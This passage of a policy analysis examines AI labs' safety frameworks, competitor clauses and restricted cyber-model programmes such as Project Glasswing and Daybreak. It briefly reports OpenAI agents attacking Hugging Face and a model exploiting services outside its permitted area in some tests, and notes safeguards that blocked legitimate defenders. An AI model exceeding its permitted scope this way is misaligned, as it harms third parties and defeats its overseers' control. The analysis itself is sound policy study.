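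On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

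Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two depends on the risk. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or stronger ones. Anthropic no longer says that a rival's carelessness could justify weakening these safeguards, so the policy is arguably firmer on this risk than the one it replaced.

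Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for AI that could do the work of its whole research staff. It recommends that any developer of such a system show that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. It says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

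None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and that makes GLM-5.3 dangerous. Anthropic's decisions about models that can hack therefore depend more on its judgment than on this policy.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic now has commitments that apply only when its rivals are far behind or careful. It will delay if it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

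One careless competitor close behind is enough to remove both duties. Similarly, in the model of a race between two teams, the leader takes every precaution when its lead is long and fewer when it is short. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival uses, if it could do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do this.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That isn't necessarily close to meeting the second test,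 because Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It clarified in July that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic can still argue that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If it relies partly on this argument while the risk across the industry is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report, as must the chief executive and the officer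 responsible for the policy.

These rules improve on a private decision. They also fit how companies make these decisions, since rivals are rarely the only reason for a release. But a board can approve a bad argument, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument about rivals played a major role.

Dropping the pledge has not stopped Anthropic from pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this.

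Anthropic may pause more readily than its critics feared, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A binding pledge is most useful when restraint becomes expensive. Anthropic went public in November and now has outside shareholders who may ask why it is holding back products.

### Clauses built into the threshold

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower the safeguards on a model that has already crossed a threshold. Other companies consider rivals' models earlier, when deciding whether their own model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

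| Company | Version | What rivals' models can affect | Main limit or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Four conditions, including a public announcement |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether it must delay, and how it justifies going ahead | Disclosure, and approval by the board and trust if the argument is important |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Protection of the weights | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security |
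| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as "critical" | Whether the harm could happen without Meta's model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The model's assessed level of danger | Available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Whether a model crosses a threshold | Public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

The last four rows give the wording in force in October 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

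In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence it had written that February, which said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But it also loosened its test for allowing weaker security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google could previously adjust a model's security level if the model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under the September wording, the comparable models only need to be publicly available and less secure, regardless of whether they have done any harm.

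Meta defines a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies offer equally dangerous models, attackers who lacked one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical. The mine owners in the asbestos case could have used the same defence. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

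The effect of a rival's release depends heavily on the baseline a policy uses. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 can't change either comparison. Microsoft compares its models with the open-weight models available at the time. As those models improve, the same Microsoft model adds less beyond them, and it may stay below a threshold that it would have crossed a year earlier. Microsoft would have no policy change to announce, because the threshold would be the same.

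That makes moving thresholds harder for outsiders to monitor than an explicit clause. Microsoft and Amazon can fairly reply that comparing a new product with existing tools is normal, and that a model no more helpful than a search engine doesn't need heavy safeguards. But the comparison becomes a problem when the existing tools include a rival's dangerous model.

### Three judgments a company has to get right

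To lower its safeguards without raising total risk, a developer has to judge the rival's capability and safeguards, and the effect of its own change. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would make these judgments.

The main danger in judging a rival's capabilities is overestimating them. Companies can't always assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It knows much less about a competitor's closed model, and competitors may exaggerate in their announcements, as Z.ai appears to have done about GLM-5.2's coding. A company that wants to weaken its safeguards might prefer to believe such claims.

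Safeguards are easy to underestimate. A company may keep its monitoring secret so that criminals can't evade it, and testers who see only the model's answers won't know about it. Different training methods can also give equal protection. Test results also depend on the tasks, which is why SaferAI and CAISI reached different conclusions about what GLM-5.2 refuses.

Both judgments are easier when the rival is an open-weight model. Any developer can download GLM-5.3, test it and retrain it as an attacker might. The developer can also be fairly sure that no hidden monitoring protects the copies. This part of the criticism is therefore weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones, and open-weight releases are the most likely reason to use a competitor clause.

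The effect on total risk is hard to judge in every case. A developer has to decide which safeguards it could relax, by how much, and how large an increase in risk would matter. Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay the same. They add that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals', especially when a favourable assessment would help them compete.

If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgments right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. Biased judgments would be worse, because the mistakes would tend to favour the same decision.

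### How standards could fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every company assessed the risks correctly. In one, a "race to the bottom", one careless release leads many companies to lower their safeguards at about the same time. Each worries about losing customers if its rules are stricter than the others', and the least responsible company effectively sets the standard for the industry.

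Decisions that are each reasonable can have a bad combined result. In the earlier example, 64 of 100 attackers got help. Suppose the 40 who didn't switch are divided equally among four careful developers, each of which blocks 90% of its share. If one developer drops its safeguards, the number of attackers who get help rises from 64 to 73, a 14% increase that its managers might call small. If all four drop theirs, the number rises to 100, a 56% increase. OpenAI's clause requires the company to consider overall risk, but it can't know how many other companies will respond to the same release.

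Standards can also fall slowly, as small increases in risk add up across releases. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" effect. Williams and colleagues suggest it could start with Meta. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it takes the model's benefits into account, so it may accept weaker safeguards for a useful model. Other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own safeguards.

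The Forum's warning deserves some weight because all six companies with competitor clauses were members when it published the report in June 2025, so it was describing a weakness in its own members' policies. It suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This commitment would help if the baseline were the usual practice of careful companies, but it would mean very little if the baseline included GLM-5.3.

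A company that lowers its safeguards may also lose public trust and face lawsuits in which it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseen. If OpenAI announced such a change, as it has promised to do, a claimant could quote the dated announcement. The most open policy is therefore probably the riskiest in court, and a company's lawyers may prefer a policy that lets it change its threshold without an announcement.

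### The case for keeping a clause

The companies' position is stronger than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests, because some safeguards do little except inconvenience honest users once an equally capable model is free to download. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard for long without industry-wide rules.

Stating an exception in advance may also be more honest than making an unconditional promise, which a company under heavy pressure may break or quietly rewrite. The public at least learns what would cause a change and what the company would have to do in return. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's disclosure rules would both reveal information that a company without such rules could keep private.

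Critics answer that other industries don't reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. A competitor clause instead takes the least careful company as its reference.

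Biology offers a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, and people in the field sometimes argue this. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly apply their clauses to themselves.

Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had kept to its conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, calls its standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell how strong OpenAI's safeguards are meant to be, they will find it hard to show that the safeguards have weakened or that they are still better than a rival's.

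The disclosure rules in both policies are worth keeping whether or not the clauses themselves are wise. The clauses would be much easier to defend if an independent body made the three judgments and the company measured any increase in risk from a fixed date.

### What the European Code permits

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats security and safety measures separately. Security measures stop people from stealing or tampering with a model, while safety measures, such as refusal training and filters, limit the harm it can do in use.

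According to Williams and colleagues, the Code's Commitment 6 appears to let a company compare its model with open-weight ones for security purposes. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The reasoning is sound as long as the open model is as capable, because a thief gains little by stealing weights when he can legally download equally good ones.

They find it less clear whether a company may use a competitor's model as its baseline for safety measures, which fall under Commitment 5. A stricter standard makes sense here because a company's filters still protect its own users from accidents.

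OpenAI's governance framework also cites the Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models. OpenAI uses the test to decide whether it must update its report on a model and does not present it as permission to weaken safeguards. A company that wanted to lower its filters in Europe because of GLM-5.3 would therefore be relying on an uncertain reading of the rules.

### Has any company used its clause?

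There is no firm evidence that any developer has publicly used a competitor clause, including after the release of GLM-5.3. A developer may still have used one, particularly if it can change its thresholds without an announcement.

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI has not used the clause. If it had, and if it had kept its promise to disclose this, it would have said so. Its statements since August 2026 describe tighter controls. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking, and said that this and the attack on Hugging Face had made stronger safeguards more urgent. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI kept a significant part of its Astra and hacking research on hold until the work could meet a tougher security standard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing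 frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the new requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI considered rivals in its reasoning but did not use them to justify weaker safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said there was an urgent need to improve safety across the industry and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models gave the company a strong reason to be careful, so its behaviour in these months may not show what it would do without such an incident.

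Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which suggests that it had not needed its older clause before replacing it. It responded to competition by rewriting the policy in advance. This may matter more for the public than a single use of the old clause would have, because the rewrite removed a general commitment and not just the safeguards on one model.

OpenAI would also find it hard to apply its clause to its best models. GLM-5.3 was still months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so weakening Astra's safeguards would probably raise overall risk, which OpenAI's conditions rule out. The clause fits older models better, since their abilities are closer to those of models anyone can already download.

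## What a careful developer can do with a temporary lead

While a developer's best model is months ahead of anything the public can download, the developer can still decide who may use the model's most dangerous abilities. It can use that time to help defenders prepare, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has long argued that careful companies should have such a lead, because others will reach the same capabilities anyway.

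### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work on the largest models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well others work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

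These reasons support staying near the frontier more than leading it. Anthropic wrote that safety work must not speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the best. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally didn't publish research on making models more capable.

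Anthropic was blunter about its rivals in a later passage, which kouteiheika quoted on the forum Hacker News. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company believes it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers.

Anthropic's executives also talk about a "race to the top". They hope that when a leading company adopts a good safeguard, customers, staff and regulators will start to expect it from everyone and competitors will copy it. A company with a weak model would have little influence of this kind.

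### What critics reply

A lead can speed up rivals. By announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed every other lab that a model could build exploits this well, and that kind of proof encourages competitors to invest. Restricting a model makes it harder to distill, because a few dozen vetted partners are easier to watch than millions of customers, but it can't hide that the capability exists.

In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Its account of holding back the first Claude fits that impression, though it isn't a promise to stay behind.

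Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also use Anthropic's argument. If five companies do, all five race, and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams mean more danger. Independent grades such as the Future of Life Institute's provide some check on which companies are more careful, but almost any company can point to a rival with a worse grade. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never explains how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or whether those labs would take any notice of its safety research.

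Matuschak also complains that the essay doesn't discuss the enormous financial incentives to go faster that the founders, funders and employees of such a company would all face. Later events give this complaint some force. In the same essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment, then dropped it in February 2026 on the ground that pausing alone would do little good. A company that needs frontier revenue to pay for frontier training will find that argument persuasive whether or not it is sound. On the other hand, Anthropic did pause general releases in November 2026, weeks after going public.

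### What would settle the disagreement

The "race to the top" is the idea that competitors will copy a leader's safeguards even when no law requires it. Safety frameworks are a fairly good example, since Anthropic published the first and others followed, although governments had also pressed for them. But weaker standards can spread too, as broad competitor clauses did from Anthropic to OpenAI. Better evidence would be rivals adopting a costly safeguard, such as restricting a profitable model, soon after the leader did, and keeping it when they started to lose customers because of it.

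The effect on timing is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened without the careful company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. At the trend's pace, OpenAI would have matched Mythos Preview four months later, in August 2026.

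Suppose that followers always need six months to release an open-weight model with any new capability. Anthropic reaches a capability first, in April, so the open-weight model appears in October and defenders get six months' warning. If Anthropic hadn't existed and OpenAI had got there first, in August, and restricted its model, the open-weight model would have appeared the following February, again after six months' warning. In that case, Anthropic's lead gave defenders no extra warning and brought the danger forward by four months. But if the company that got there in August had released its model without safeguards, defenders would have had no warning.

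OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking models in 2026, which suggests that it might have been careful even without Anthropic's example. But it did so after Anthropic had set that example, which is also what we would expect in a race to the top. Internal records of how OpenAI made the decision would help show which explanation is right.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux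 Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Starting with companies like these makes sense because many others depend on their code. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, even if they have never heard of Mythos Preview.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. These are mostly the partners' own counts, and few outsiders can check them because partners keep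 the details private until users have had time to update.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

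### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, are more detailed. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May 22 totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated its totals on November 2.

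| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws outstanding in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

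The estimate is rough. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without independent review, so some are probably false alarms. It also removed duplicates from the November count of reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the number of new reports since May is somewhat uncertain. These uncertainties are unlikely to eliminate a gap of more than six to one.

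People are the bottleneck at almost every stage. Six outside security firms check whether the flaws are real, and by November they had confirmed 6,009 (including duplicates) of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Only 1,862 findings had gone through this process and reached maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

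Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security tool and the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to check the report, write a fix and publish it. A better model can therefore help a bank fix its own software sooner than the open-source libraries that software relies on.

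### A guarded release to the public

In its June announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. It also said that it did not have safeguards good enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. The safeguards were not precise enough, because the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it.

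Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public anyway, and kept a version called Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The US government then temporarily suspended access to both. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in dangerous areas, including hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. They differ in who gets access and which safeguards apply.

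Fable 5 doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic had said earlier in June. A filter can block nearly all advanced hacking work without distinguishing attackers from defenders. Such a filter also blocks defenders, as Claude's safeguards did to Hugging Face staff during a real attack that July.

Fable customers get nearly the full ability when the safeguards don't intervene. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This split lets Anthropic earn money from a frontier model without selling its most dangerous functions to everyone, so restraint costs it less revenue. However, a jailbreak could expose those functions, a weakness that a model with no public access doesn't have.

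Anthropic also limits the risk from vetted users. By default, it keeps their requests for 30 days to monitor them for misuse. Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions on several of its models, and life science researchers have a similar programme.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also gives vetted defenders access that the public doesn't get. In June 2026 it offered them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised in security work. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers deal with flaws.

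In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws, review code, analyse malicious software and respond to attacks, with some safeguards still in place. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work, including offensive tasks that a company authorises against its own systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it made the change because attackers would increasingly use AI and defenders had limited time to prepare. Many defenders had also complained that frontier models refused their requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

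On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and rated it Critical for hacking. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and 588 of those flaws were new, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same testing system.

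*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux project cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 for each flaw with a working exploit. That price would hardly deter a criminal group with a comparable model, because the group would need only one good exploit and could start with whichever program its victims use.

Accounts differ on how far the repairs have progressed. The Vanguard USA, relying on CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched all the flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes was continuing. CNA reported that Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes. The more cautious accounts are easier to believe because maintainers have been slow to deal with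 Anthropic's reports.

OpenAI had another reason to limit access because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. In OpenAI's tests, the model avoided exploiting services outside the permitted area 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The failure rate therefore fell from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. A company running thousands of sessions might still see a few failures, and real networks may confuse the model in ways the tests don't.

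### The adaptation buffer

Glasswing and Daybreak both assume that attackers will eventually get similar models. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period before they do an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She defines it as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

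Governments can hope to track the few companies able to train the very best model, but as costs fall, they can't track everyone with a model good enough to attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent control would become more invasive and less effective.

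Toner therefore wants governments and companies to use the delay to make attacks less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides this work into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage. For hacking, restricting access to AI models helps avoid attacks, patches defend against them, and tested backups let a hospital recover. Much of this work doesn't require AI. In biology, Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

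Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, either by keeping a model private or by securing its weights. They can also start the buffer earlier by using tests and forecasts to recognise a danger, so that preparation begins before anyone has finished building the dangerous model. Toner thinks both are worth doing, and the second doesn't require a developer to withhold anything from customers.

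Her proposal deals with misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. She also warns that there may be too little time to adapt, particularly if several threats arrive together or somebody finds a way to make public models much better at hacking.

### What four to seven months allow

AISI estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough length for the buffer. A buffer starting on April 7 would end between August 7 and November 7, 2026. That is only a guess for Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump.

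Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. Anthropic then follows the software industry's convention and usually waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. The two steps take about 59 days, which fits within the four-month buffer if the report goes out by early June. But if the maintainer needs nearly the full 90 days that the convention allows, the process takes about 135 days, which is longer than the buffer.

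Users also have to install the patch. Anthropic's total counts every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed it. The table shows how many users would still be exposed when attackers get a comparable model, assuming that each patch is released two weeks after the vulnerability is reported and that half of the remaining unpatched users install it in each 30-day period. The installation rate is invented.

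| When the maintainer gets the report | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 8% | 1% |
| Day 60 | 33% | 4% |
| Day 120 | 100% | 16% |
| Maintainer never patches | 100% | 100% |

Three extra months help a lot with flaws reported late, but not with flaws that nobody fixes. Exposure also depends on how quickly users install patches. If the share of users without a given patch halved every 90 days rather than every 30, 44% would still be exposed after four months, even if the flaw was reported on the first day. Equipment in factories and hospitals may well be patched even more slowly, since stopping a machine to update it can be expensive or unsafe.

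The last row of the table shows the biggest problem in practice. By November 2, five days before a seven-month buffer would have ended, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The two-week average covers only flaws that have been fixed, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

A buffer of this length is therefore enough for a large software company to repair much of its own code and for attentive users to install the fixes, but not enough to clean up open-source software as a whole. Some other precautions, such as requiring two-factor authentication, turning off unneeded services and keeping good logs, are quicker and don't depend on finding each flaw. AISI recommended similar basic measures after its tests showed that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security.

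Defenders also have to start preparing for the next model before they have finished preparing for the current one. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the tasks would become 1.8 times as long during a four-month buffer and 2.8 times as long during a seven-month one. By the time open models such as GLM-5.3 approach the level of Mythos Preview, the leading closed models are well beyond it.

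### Who gets protected

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members. If "hundreds of thousands" need access, as Anthropic says, the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic has since opened other routes for vetted security teams, and OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak. But most organisations still have to rely on public models with their safeguards on.

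Those safeguards can leave a defender worse equipped than an attacker. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against people using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. On a test that required exploits to work remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all. A defender doesn't always need a working exploit, but one helps prove that a flaw is real and urgent, and busy maintainers may ignore a report without it.

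Organisations outside the programmes benefit when members fix shared software. A dentist's office can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it if Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation use it well. But the office gets much less help with a badly configured network or a booking system from a small local supplier, and no Glasswing partner is likely to look at either.

Anthropic and OpenAI also decide who is important enough to get access. Anthropic worked closely with the US government on the June expansion, and its focus on attacks that could affect 100 million people is a reasonable way to reduce total harm. But the launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, and a small country's electricity supplier could never meet a test based only on the number of people affected. The Hacker News commenter Kouteiheika fears a world in which the rich and powerful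 have the full technology and everyone else gets a heavily censored version. The price of access has at least fallen, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to starting prices of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

Giving access to every applicant would defeat the purpose, since attackers would apply too. Having an independent body decide who gets access, with published criteria and a way to appeal, could reduce the developers' power over competitors and foreign institutions. But it would probably also be slower, and a few weeks are a substantial part of a four-month buffer.

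### Whether the warnings were marketing

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how good the product is. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2, and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to criticism that his explainer had been alarmist and put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

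Anthropic's claims were hard to check partly because it had published few examples. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, noted in June that Anthropic had claimed thousands of serious findings but that its public list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for almost three weeks. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy would also make any exaggeration harder to detect.

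Anthropic partly solved this with cryptographic hashes. For each finding, it calculates a short code from the full description and publishes only the code. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. By November its list of codes had 7,349 entries. A code can prove that Anthropic had written up a particular flaw by the time it published the code, but not that the flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it.

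Epoch AI's June review addresses the claim about older models. It separates finding flaws from building exploits for them, two skills often confused in that argument. To measure exploit-building, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test that skill, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and even three months would be a real advance.

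The review also explains why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models, though newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym could.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Public records of high and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and an older model might also have found many of the flaws given the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity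 flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Curl is a hard test because other AI tools had already searched it and may have left little to find. The result still supports LeCun's view that cheaper models could do a good part of this work. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in searching was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws mattered. This helps when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but it is a more modest gain than a large improvement in finding flaws.

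Anthropic's claim was therefore well founded for exploits but unproven for discovery. Exploits are the better reason to restrict the model, because they turn a known but unpatched flaw into a way to break in, and many such flaws are now public. Some of Epoch AI's benchmark scores came from the developers, but AISI's tests also found a large jump. Anthropic surely gained publicity from its warning, and it charged partners for use beyond their free credits. But it also gave up about two months of general sales, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only publicity.

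## The release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 and what followed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected attackers to get a similar model eventually. In its April announcement, the company warned that such abilities could soon reach developers who were not committed to deploying them safely. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, which Anthropic published on May 22, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted that models on Mythos Preview's level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027.

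Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about three months after that forecast. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived". If they were right, even the early end of the forecast was about three months too late. But GLM-5.3 comes much closer to Mythos Preview on some tests than on others.

### A two-week delay

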